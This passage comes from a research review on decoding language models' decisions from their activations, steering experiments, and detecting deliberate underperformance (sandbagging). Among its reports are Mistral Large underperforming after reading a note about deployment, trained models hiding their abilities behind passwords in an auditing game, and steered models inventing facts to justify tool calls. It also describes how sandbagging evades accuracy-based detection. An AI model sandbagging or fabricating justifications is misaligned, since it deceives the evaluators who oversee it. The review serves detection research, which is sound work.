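The researchers conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins, and that one pass through the model is enough to read them. The single pass reproduced the distribution of repeated forced answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.98. It can therefore replace sampling forced answers many times and use less compute, but the correlation does not measure how well forced answers match reasoned ones. The pass also usually gave a spread of candidates instead of one settled answer, and on about two-thirds of questions reasoning made the leading candidate more probable, so "leaning towards an answer" would be a better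 description than "fixed".

What 67% shows depends on how consistent the model is when it reasons. If a single reasoned answer matched the most common one 75% of the time, 67% would be close to the highest rate we could expect. If it matched 95% of the time, 67% would mean that reasoning was changing many answers.

A deeper objection is that demanding an answer may cause the decision it seems to reveal, since even an undecided model has to write something. Boppana and colleagues note that a forced answer can draw on activations from every layer of the earlier text, and that the model runs a few more passes before it answers. It may therefore decide during those passes, after the researcher has stopped it. Monkeys might also decide when the dots vanish, but they had practised answering on cue, whereas a model may rarely have seen an empty reasoning section followed by a demand for an answer.

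The first monkey experiment suggests a way to check this. A researcher can record a probe's reading before adding the demand, so that the demand can't affect it, and then compare the forced answers with the rates that the reading predicts. If the forced answers split evenly when the reading is near zero, the model was probably undecided and the demand produced the answer. If the model gives the same answer 95% of the time when the reading is 3, it was already strongly inclined towards that answer.

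Another approach, used by Zhou and colleagues, is to let the model continue freely many times from the same point and count the answers. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used repeated continuations to track how the likely answer changed with each token that GPT-3.5 wrote. Sometimes a single token took the model from low to high confidence in a final answer. This method avoids artificially demanding an answer, but it measures which answer the model will probably reach, including the effect of any reasoning still to come. A forced answer is closer to the present decision, but the demand may have altered that decision.

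### Steering towards the other answer

With a language model, researchers can also change the internal activity directly. The usual method is *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The direction v is often the average activation before one answer minus the average before the other, and α, the *dose*, sets the size and sign of the push. The probe from the first section has weights of 2 and −1. With activations of 0.9 and 0.3, its output is 1.5, or a probability of 82%. Adding the direction (−1, 1) at a dose of 1 changes the activations to −0.1 and 1.3 and the output to −1.5, or 18%. The test is whether the model's answer also changes, because the probe's output changes by arithmetic alone and would do so even if the probe had found something irrelevant.

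Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tried this on instruction-tuned models, which follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. Probes at the last token before the reasoning predicted the final answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks. The researchers now say that pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction often flips the answer, and that for most combinations of model and task it clearly beats the control, a push at right angles to that direction. They originally reported that steering flipped over half of the answers, significantly more than the control did, but have since dropped that overall figure.

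After steering, the models' reasoning was sometimes false and sometimes irrelevant. In one question, Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament. The steered model wrote that this meant Ada had finished above Mel, and concluded that Ada came first. In another case, a model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit but then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

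The same team also altered the reasoning text instead of the activations. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer changed 10% to 78% of answers. The models apparently had an answer before they reasoned, but often changed it when the reasoning text implied a different one.

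Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered their two reasoning models towards or away from calling a tool. Probes on activations from before the reasoning began had predicted the action with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. The models were about to write their reasoning at that point, so the result can't be explained by the action being the next thing they wrote. But the prompt lists the available tools, and a reader could often guess the action from that list alone. A text-only baseline, like the one in *Why2Speak*, would show how much the activations add, as the motion-only model did for the monkeys.

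Steering flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the flip rates at the strongest dose, with reasoning switched on and 100 test cases for each figure.

| Model and benchmark | Pushed away from calling a tool | Pushed towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
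| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. When steered towards a tool call, it reasoned that the user wanted the song, that the available function was for volume, and that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100".

Two other language models classified how each steered response differed from the original. They agreed on the category for 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, the reasoning supported the call with invented facts or user wishes, and in the other 5 it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it. For steering away from a call, the two models agreed on 27 changed decisions, 18 of which mainly showed longer hesitation. So the finding that reasoning justifies the changed decision applies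 best to steering towards action.

Neither study shows that a decision made before the reasoning caused the final answer. Both studies took the direction from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it at every later token, including those in the answer. In Esakkiraja's results, the strongest steering flipped only 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when reasoning was switched off. If steering had worked by changing a decision that was already complete, removing the reasoning should not have weakened the effect so much. Some of the effect probably builds up while the model writes.

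Results also differ between reasoning models. Cox's team flipped GPT-OSS-20B's answers hardly more often than the control did, even on a task where a probe predicted the model's answer with an AUC above 0.9. They suggest that reasoning models work out the answer mostly in the text. But Esakkiraja and colleagues had left this model out of their steering tests because they thought its architecture needed a different technique, so the method may explain the lack of flips.

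### Whether steering changes the decision or the output

Steering that makes a model write "B" may have changed its judgement, or may only have made the letter B more likely. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, distinguished these possibilities by reassigning the letters, much as Wang's group had swapped the monkeys' targets. The models had to say whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. The researchers computed steering directions while A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then kept those directions fixed and relabelled the options so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal.

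A direction that had pushed towards "expected" should now favour A if it acts on the meaning, and C if it acts on the letter. On average, the directions acted on the letters. Before the change, steering raised the log odds of the target by 4.63, whether counted by letter or by meaning. Afterwards, it raised the log odds of the old letter by 3.00 and lowered those of the intended meaning by 0.33. The letter effect appeared mainly in later layers. On another dataset, about moral judgements of actions, the directions acted on meaning more than letters. Researchers can't tell which effect steering had if they test it with only one assignment of letters.

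A more direct remedy is to remove the part of the direction that points towards the answer letters. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, did this with models playing simple two-player games. Their direction represented how strongly the payoffs favoured one action. In two versions of Qwen2.5, removing the letter component almost eliminated the effect of steering at layer 79 but left it largely intact at layer 65. Steering at layer 79 had therefore mostly acted directly on the output. At layer 65, steering shifted both models' preference towards the better action in all nine games where one action is better whatever the opponent does.

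Shifting a model's choice by steering does not show that the model ordinarily uses the signal. In the base version of Qwen2.5, which has had no instruction training, a probe could read the payoff incentive with an AUC of 0.85, but the strength of the internal signal did not help predict the choice once the payoffs were known. Steering along the signal still shifted the model's preference. Ferraz and colleagues therefore distinguish between information that is present, information the model uses, and information that can change the choice when amplified. A decoder of the internal decision has to read information the model uses, but steering tests only whether amplifying the information has an effect.

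A shift in preference may also not change the answer. In Ferraz's games, the results for the models' actual choices were inconclusive. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues found that steering moved their decision variable δ but did not reliably flip final answers.

Researchers can reduce steering's direct effect on the answer by steering the model during its reasoning and stopping before it answers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares this with steering throughout, in experiments on risky choices. If the answer still changes, the steering must have worked through something the model wrote or computed earlier. That could be a changed decision or reasoning that happened to lead to a different answer.

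None of these remedies separates an internal decision from a planned false report, because the directions come from the model's own answers. A sharper test would use a model that answers wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model is told to give the wrong answer when choosing between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. It internally picks Canberra as the true answer and writes "Sydney". If a push towards Sydney changes the internal decision, the model should now write "Canberra", because it is still following the instruction to be wrong. If the push changes only the planned report, the model will keep writing "Sydney".

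### Controls for direction and dose

Any large push can disturb a model enough to change its answer, so researchers need to test an equally large push in another direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried a push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. This is good evidence that size alone doesn't explain their results, though they tested only one alternative direction.

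A random direction can also change the outcome. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that one random direction lowered the rate of "social" story outcomes by 6.6 percentage points at one dose and 7.8 at double that dose. The chosen direction had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 24 points relative to the random one at the lower dose and lowering it by 18 when reversed. Without the random control, readers could not have known how much of the change was specific to the chosen direction.

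*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) goes further by using three kinds of control, with 20 sampled directions for each comparison. The first uses random directions of the same size as the real one. The second uses directions derived from the same examples with shuffled labels. For the third, the researchers adjusted the strength of the control direction until it disrupted answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real one did. This control is the strictest because two directions of equal size can disturb a model by very different amounts. The real directions increased the intended behaviour by an average of 0.124, while the effects of all three controls stayed near zero.

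A random direction can also be a weak control for *patching*, which sets the activity along a direction to its average value in the opposite kind of case. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) points out that the two averages are nearly equal along a random direction, so patching it barely changes the activations. This control can show that the patching procedure itself does no harm, but not that a change as large as the one along the tested direction would have had no effect. The paper adds a control based on an instruction to always or never ask the user a question, which does separate the two kinds of case. It also includes a "belief" direction that a probe could find but that had no causal effect when patched either way.

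Researchers should also vary the dose. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, doses of 4, 8 and 12 towards a tool call flipped 16%, 38% and 62% of decisions, a steady rise that would be expected if the direction matters. For GLM-Z1-9B on the same benchmark, the rates for pushes away from a call were 10%, 9% and 11%, so tripling the dose made almost no difference. Very large doses damage the model. Under a strong push, one of Cox's models began to use the nonsense word "choyevness" to describe a situation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested ten doses from strongly negative to strongly positive, along with a dose of zero. The response fell back at the largest positive dose, which the researchers attribute to this kind of damage. Testing only one large dose could therefore hide a direction's real effect or make an irrelevant direction look powerful.

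### What a model allows that a brain does not

After the dots vanish, nobody can know what the monkey would have chosen if they had stayed on the screen, so Peixoto and colleagues had to compare averages over thousands of trials. A researcher with access to a model's weights can save its state at any token and return to it as often as necessary. If the model always writes the most probable token, any difference between two runs should come from the intervention. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses this method and includes a run with an intervention dose of zero, because different software can produce slightly different text from the same model.

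If a probe's output suggests that a model has switched from Canberra to Sydney, exact replay lets the researcher test both stages. They can force an answer at the point where the probe indicates Canberra, then go back, let the model continue, and force another where the probe indicates Sydney. They can also let the model run uninterrupted from each point and record its final answer. Steering can start from the same two points, applied at one token or at every token, with the answer letters assigned to the cities in either order.

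Researchers can also record all of a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a brain. This helps less than it seems to, because many directions in the data predict the answer, and researchers still have to work out which of them the model uses.

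## What outputs reveal without access to the internals

Outsiders can rarely see a commercial model's activations, but they can see more than its written answer. Many companies show users the scores of the 20 most likely next tokens, and anyone can ask a model how confident it is. If these outputs already separate right answers from wrong ones, a probe of the activations that does the same has not revealed anything hidden.

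### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists studying perception developed *signal detection theory*, which distinguishes two reasons for a wrong yes-or-no answer. *Sensitivity* is how well a person's evidence separates cases where the right answer is yes from cases where it is no. The *criterion* is how much evidence the person needs before answering yes. If two radiologists have equal sensitivity, the one with the lower criterion will report more tumours that aren't there and miss fewer real ones.

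Both quantities come from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of "yes" cases that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of "no" cases that get a yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here d′ is the sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. Suppose one model answers yes to 84% of "yes" cases and 50% of "no" cases, while another answers yes to 50% and 16%, respectively. Both have a d′ of 1, and with equal numbers of each case both are right 67% of the time. But their criteria are −0.5 and +0.5, so the first should answer yes less often and the second more often.

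In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a real pair like this. On a test of when to call an external tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, when cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't were given equal weight. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

A model can also seem reluctant to act merely because it is biased toward the word "No". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing a question about whether using a tool was wise, for example by asking whether using it would be a mistake. With the reversed question, a bias toward "No" makes the model seem more willing to act. If the model's criterion on their evidence scale is +4 with the normal wording and −3 with the reversed wording, the bias accounts for 3.5 and the real criterion is 0.5. The bias explained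 most of the reluctance in four of the 16 models they tested this way, while the other twelve remained reluctant after correcting for it.

### A verdict behind a badly placed threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* applies this distinction to claims that models know more than they show. Its main experiment used an instruction-tuned version of the 0.6-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier. Given some premises and a conclusion, the model answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. The researchers used 600 valid conclusions and 600 invalid ones, each made from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as adding a "not". The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

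The model answered YES for every conclusion because its logit margin between YES and NO was always above zero, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. The size of the margin still separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, without any training. A linear probe reached an AUC of 0.964 on forms of argument it had not seen in training, though the distinction it detected was also visible in the logits.

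Suppose the margins for two valid conclusions are 4.1 and 3.3, and those for two invalid ones are 2.6 and 2.2. A model that answers YES whenever the margin is positive gets two of the four right. If it required a margin above 2.93, it would get all four right. The researchers fitted a threshold on 29 of the 30 forms of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each form. The fitted thresholds averaged 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well without an answer key, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

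Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. The average margin moved almost exactly to zero, the ranking of the conclusions stayed broadly similar, and accuracy rose to 81%. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any threshold on the original margins achieved, so the reasoning probably added information.

A threshold applied to saved margins changes only the criterion. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can also change the answers and the model's apparent confidence in them. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, raised the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 in three models. One model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59.2% to 33.6%, but the probabilities it gave its answers separated right from wrong better than before.

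In larger models, the probe had little left to add:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The largest model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 responses, which accounts for most of its drop in accuracy. A small difference in AUC can still matter for individual questions. The probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model misjudged.

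Part of the probe's success did not depend on logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, apparently because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible on their own. The researchers also made some invalid conclusions by swapping who did what while keeping the same words. For these, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model had used the premises.

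### Telling three cases apart

The study turns these comparisons into a procedure for diagnosing a model whose answers are no better than chance. The researcher chooses questions with known answers and requires a one-word reply, so that the style of the reply can't reveal the answer. The researcher then calculates the AUC of the logit margin, trains a probe, and tests the probe on a different kind of question. The two AUCs indicate one of three diagnoses.

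| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low AUC | Similarly low AUC | Neither |

"Concealed" here means that the information exists in the activations but doesn't affect the difference between the two output scores. It doesn't imply intention. A misplaced threshold is an output fault, like answer thrashing, unless there is evidence that the model moved it on purpose.

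The researchers tried the procedure on a second task, in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model judges whether it ends at a given position. Each wrong position was the correct endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue to the answer. The smallest model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model had not worked out where the ant was. On paths of two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.59 and 0.70. This result falls between the rows of the table, because the probe detected a weak signal that the margin mostly missed. A result of "absent" means only that a linear probe found no signal.

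The table does not cover margins with an AUC far below 0.5. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to reply "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, one ordering of the options gave an AUC of 0.03, meaning that the margin ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. Reversing every answer would fix this, but no choice of threshold can.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a reversal with ordinary answer words. Six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in all six. However, the answers of one model, Apertus, had a d′ of −0.88, meaning it scored the false statement as more likely to be true in about 73% of comparisons. A probe trained on statements without "not" made the same kind of mistake, so Apertus's answers may have reflected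 whether the city is in the country, ignoring the negation. Laubrock did not test this explanation on individual statements. After training on example dialogues, Apertus's answers separated the true and false statements perfectly.

This is a stronger case for internal access than the logic task. Reversing Apertus's original scores would give an AUC of about 0.73, far below the probe's 1. But an outside observer may see more than two scores. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly carried information that affected the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. With more of the output scores, a probe could also recover details that nobody had asked about, such as the size and material of a blue sphere when the question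 was only whether there was one. Comparing a probe with a single margin can therefore understate what the outputs reveal.

### When surface features are enough

The three-way diagnosis depends on the one-word format. When the models in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* wrote conclusions in their own words, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, the AUC was 0.947 for the text features and 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which any reader could notice.

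Careless grading can make a probe look better than it is. If a conclusion counts as correct when it contains certain keywords, the grade depends partly on the wording, and a probe can predict the grade by detecting the wording. Even when the probes read the activations before the answer, four simple measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted correctness better than every probe.

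The same difficulty arises when a model judges a text that someone else wrote. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On short chat messages, probes of the models' activations had a median d′ of 1.35, while a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 1.73. For most models, the answers on these messages had a d′ below zero. The activations contained information about who wrote the messages, but so did the words. The probes may therefore have detected a message's style rather than the model's decision about who wrote it.

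### The case for hidden knowledge

Other researchers think internal access reveals much more than outputs do. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. They also used a probe to choose the best of 30 answers from the same model.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the claim more precise by defining knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For each question, they form every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculate

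K = correctly ordered pairs / all pairs

In one example, Gemma 2 9B had to say which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Pairing each of the two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was correct, and scoring by the probability of "True", ranked it higher in five. A probe ranked it higher in all eight.

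The researchers tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. The probe beat all three output scores for every model and every type of question. K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best output score, and the difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never wrote it in 1,000 attempts.

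A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because K, like AUC, depends only on how the answers are ranked.

Training might explain some of the gap, because Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on labelled answers to other questions, whereas the output scores had no such training. The probe could have learned general features of right answers, such as that full company names are more often correct. It may also have partly learned to spot odd wording, since its right examples were the model's first-choice answers and its wrong examples came from highly random sampling. Neither possibility easily explains how it recognised so many right answers that the model never wrote. Still, using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% when choosing by the model's probability of writing each answer.

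### Errors that stated confidence misses

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) looked for a similar gap in arithmetic problems with several steps. The researchers planted a mistake in an earlier step, such as a result ten times too large, and let the model continue. They used four models and tested one of them both with and without extended reasoning. In every case, a probe distinguished problems with a planted mistake from those without one, with an AUC above 0.98. Without extended reasoning, the models never expressed doubt. When the models were required to give a confidence score, they gave only two values, and the error rates at those values were indistinguishable.

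The same probe could not predict whether a planted mistake would spoil the final answer; its AUC was 0.47 to 0.53, no better than guessing. In another test, the researchers had the model redo the mistaken step whenever the probe detected a problem. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of cases, down from at least 96%, but the answers did not become more accurate. The probe therefore seems to have detected something about the prompt that had little influence on the final answer.

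The probe may also have detected something simpler than a mistake in the reasoning. When it read the last token, most of the signal appeared after the first layer, which seems early for a model to have checked a calculation. It could have recognized some of the planted results by their digits and units. But a probe trained on four types of mistake detected the fifth with an AUC above 0.91, so it had learned more than the appearance of one type.

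Goel and colleagues also tried six measures based on the model's token probabilities, and the best had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.69 for detecting a planted mistake. All six measured uncertainty in the text the model was writing, and none measured the margin between yes and no when the model is asked directly whether the earlier step is right. The logic experiment suggests that this margin could contain much of the information the probe found.

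A model's stated confidence is a weak alternative to a probe. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 models with people on two-choice questions. The models' stated confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people. The models' token probabilities did about as well as people's confidence. In a separate task where they could bet high or low on each answer, 37 of the 54 models made the same bet every time.

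### A measurement that could settle the dispute

The two sides agree that a model can often recognise a right answer that it doesn't write. They disagree about how much a probe adds once researchers have made good use of the outputs. In the logic task, a probe added between 0.008 and 0.076 to the AUC, while Gekhman and colleagues found a 40% advantage on a different measure. The tasks also differ, because a logic problem contains everything needed to solve it, while naming the manufacturer of a bus requires the model to recall a fact. If the model rarely produces the name, its probability can be a poor guide to whether the model knows it, which may be one reason the gap was larger for facts.

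In a direct test, researchers would put the factual questions into the yes-or-no format. They would ask whether each candidate answer is correct, using several wordings and both orders of the options, and record the activations and all the available output scores. They would then train one classifier on the output scores and the text of the candidate answer, and another on the activations, using the same labelled examples. Finally, they would test both on a type of question that neither had seen, such as questions about manufacturers after training on questions about authors and spouses.

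If the classifier with access to the activations still ranked the answers much better, the activations would contain information that the model's outputs don't reveal. If its advantage disappeared, the earlier gap probably came from the probe's training or from a poor choice of output scores. Even a large advantage would not show that the model had decided on the right answer.

### The clinical test for feigned impairment

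When someone answers wrongly on purpose, the answers alone can sometimes reveal it. Neuropsychologists use *symptom validity tests* to check whether a patient is feigning an impairment. Typically, each question has two options. A patient who doesn't know the answers will get about half of them right by guessing, so one who scores far below half must have recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

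Suppose the test has 40 questions and the patient gets 12 right. The probability of exactly k right answers by guessing is C(40, k)/2⁴⁰, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 40. Adding this up for every k from 0 to 12 gives

P(12 or fewer) = 9,119,901,052 / 1,099,511,627,776 ≈ 0.0083

Only about one guesser in 120 would score this low on a single test, but a guesser who took twelve such tests would have about a 10% chance of doing so at least once. A common correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. With an overall error rate of 1%, this correction lowers the highest score that counts as evidence of avoidance from 12 to 9.

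A low score is strong evidence, but most people who feign would escape detection. A patient who knows all the answers and deliberately gets half wrong scores 20, the same as a typical guesser. One who chooses the wrong answer 60% of the time scores 12 or lower on only about 13% of tests. Cacioli (2026) notes in *Below-Chance Blindness* that scores below chance are rare even among people who feign, so clinicians combine several tests.

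### Small models told to underperform

Cacioli tried the clinical test on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. They answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The prompt told them to underperform deliberately, as if they were much weaker models. Accuracy was not significantly below 10% in any of the 12 combinations of model and subject, and the lowest was 15.6%.

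Qwen and Phi largely ignored the instruction to do badly, giving the same answer as before to between 61% and 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B did follow it, and its accuracy in psychology, for example, fell from 57.6% to 41.8%. But it seems to have done so by favouring certain letters, choosing E for 32% of questions and F for 26%, regardless of which answer was right. On physics questions whose right answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to do badly.

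When Cacioli asked the models to choose the option least likely to be correct, accuracy fell as low as 2.4% for Qwen and 3.0% for Phi, so both could avoid right answers when instructed to. Llama's accuracy never fell below 10%.

The ten-option format made avoidance harder to detect in the more difficult subjects. Llama normally got 27.4% of the physics questions right. If it knew about 19% of the answers and guessed the rest, it would still get about 8% right after avoiding every answer it knew. The test was designed to detect an accuracy of 6% or less, so it would probably have missed this. In psychology, the same calculation gives 4.7%, which the test should have caught. But Llama's actual scores were so far above these figures that systematic avoidance is unlikely in either subject.

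Llama's preference for E did not depend on the content of the option there. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli moved every option to a new position to test whether the preference came from the questions instead of the letter, for instance because attractive wrong answers often appeared at E. Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions before the move and 49.9% after it. After the move, it got 72.1% right when the right answer was at E and 4.3% right when it was at A.

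The content of the options still influenced Llama's choices somewhat. If Llama had chosen E regardless of content, it would have got about 50% right at that position, not 72.1%. It therefore favoured E when E was the right answer, whereas a model avoiding right answers would have chosen it less often. Individual answers were also less stable than the overall pattern. Llama kept the same letter on 37.3% of questions, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had set in advance as evidence of a fixed position rule. On 19.7%, it followed the option to its new letter.

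The 4.3% at position A shows how the clinical test can go wrong with language models. It is well below the 10% expected from guessing, so if every right answer happened to be at A, the low score would look like deliberate avoidance. Researchers need to spread right answers evenly across positions before they treat a low score as evidence of knowledge.

Cacioli suggests looking for a sudden preference for certain letters as a separate sign of sandbagging. Only one of the three models showed it, and nobody yet knows how often other unusual prompts would produce the same preference in an honest model. The experiments used small models that were explicitly told to underperform. A more capable model, or one with its own reason to underperform, could identify the right answers and avoid them.

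A model that underperforms on purpose, or sandbags, does not need to score below chance. Cacioli describes a 2025 auditing exercise in which models trained to sandbag imitated the scores of weaker models, which defeated detection methods based on accuracy. A model that could answer 90% of two-choice questions correctly but deliberately scores 60% would look like a weaker model performing at full ability.

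## Recovering answers that a model withholds

Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge and its developer suspects sandbagging. The developer may have any of three aims, each of which needs its own evidence: to show that the model can do better, to show that it is holding back on purpose, or to recover the answers it would otherwise have given.

A probe that reads the right answers from a model's activations would recover withheld answers directly. It could also help show that the model is underperforming, but only against a baseline, because probes sometimes beat an honest model's written answers too, as Gekhman and colleagues found for factual questions. For example, if the probe picks the right option on 80% of the questions and the model's written answers are right on 60%, the probe leads by 20 points. If the same probe leads by 8 points when the model has no reason to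 hold back, only about 12 of the 20 points need another explanation.

Decoding the right answer from a model's internal state does little to show that the model withheld it on purpose, because an output fault such as answer thrashing can also leave the right answer readable there. A better test is to keep the questions the same but change what a low score would achieve.

Decoding also suits multiple-choice questions, where the decoded option is the whole answer, better than tests with many dependent steps. If the test is to break into a computer in thirty steps, a probe might recover the correct next command from the model's internal state. But a model that fails at step four never reaches the later steps, so there is nothing to decode for them.

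### Whether there is an answer to read

A sandbagging model may work out the right answer and then give a different one, or it may never work it out. When Cacioli told Llama-3-8B to do badly, it mostly answered with the same few letters, which takes little knowledge of the right answer. On a problem that needs several written steps, a model that makes a deliberate mistake in the first step may never reach the correct result, so its activations may not contain the answer even though it has the ability to solve the problem.

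Models told to answer wrongly often seem to compute the right option, since Dingeto could usually find it with a probe. The evidence from models trained to sandbag is harder to interpret, because much of it comes from restoring their performance. If a model scores 60% normally and 90% after a brief intervention that teaches it nothing new, it must already have had the ability, but it may not have computed the right answers until after the intervention.

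### Adding noise to the weights

An early method restored a sandbagging model's performance without reading its activations. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added random numbers to a model's weights. They expected a sandbagging model to improve because the noise would disrupt the sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying ability, while an honest model would only get worse.

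They raised the noise in small steps, measured accuracy at each step, and normally repeated the process five times with different random numbers. They summarised the result as an improvement ratio:

φ = m / b

Here b is the accuracy without noise and m is the best accuracy at any noise level. A model that scores 30% without noise and 60% at its best has a ratio of 2.

The ratios ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3 when models were told to underperform, and from 1.00 to 1.14 when the same models were told to do their best. Even an honest model's ratio can exceed 1 because the method picks the best of many noisy scores. The very high ratios partly reflect low starting points, since a rise from 5% to 50% gives a ratio of 10, while one from 50% to 95% gives only 1.9.

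One model, Mistral Large, underperformed without being told to. Its prompt asked for maximum performance on school maths problems, but a developer's note among the files said the model would not be deployed if it did too well. Adding noise raised its accuracy by a factor of 1.5, compared with only 1.08 when the note said the model would not be deployed if it did badly. These are single measurements, but the comparison is a good one because reversing the note changes what a low score achieves without changing the maths. It therefore gives evidence about whether the model underperformed on purpose, as well as about its ability.

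### A contest between two teams

Noise worked less well in a harder test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks. Two models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on computer-security exercises. The other three models weren't sandbagging, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to attract suspicion. For comparison, the blue team also had a small model that it knew to be honest.

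The blue team first spent 160 person-hours on the models. It could read transcripts, change prompts and apply probes, but not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would average 2.5. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for every harmless model and recommended Cedar as the only one fit for use. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. It now identified Cedar as sandbagging, but was no longer confident about Oak.

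One of the harmless models, Yew, was the small honest model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team didn't know this and put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, because it had expected a model of that size to do better.

The researchers tried further methods after the game, when they knew which models were which.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious in Cedar, some odd behaviour in Oak, false alarms about harmless models |
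| Changing the prompt | Larger gains for some harmless models than for Cedar |
| Probes for deception | Raised scores for Cedar but not for Oak, and false alarms |
| Probes for sandbagging (after the game) | Similar, but no signal from Cedar on a set of reasoning tasks |
| Noise in the weights (after the game) | Slightly larger gains on tasks where the models held back |
| Splitting activations into interpretable features (after the game) | Some suspicious features, but a risk of false alarms |
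| Training on one correct example of the task | Full recovery for Cedar and Oak, and gains for some harmless models |
| Training on a different task | Recovery for Cedar but not for Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No recovery |

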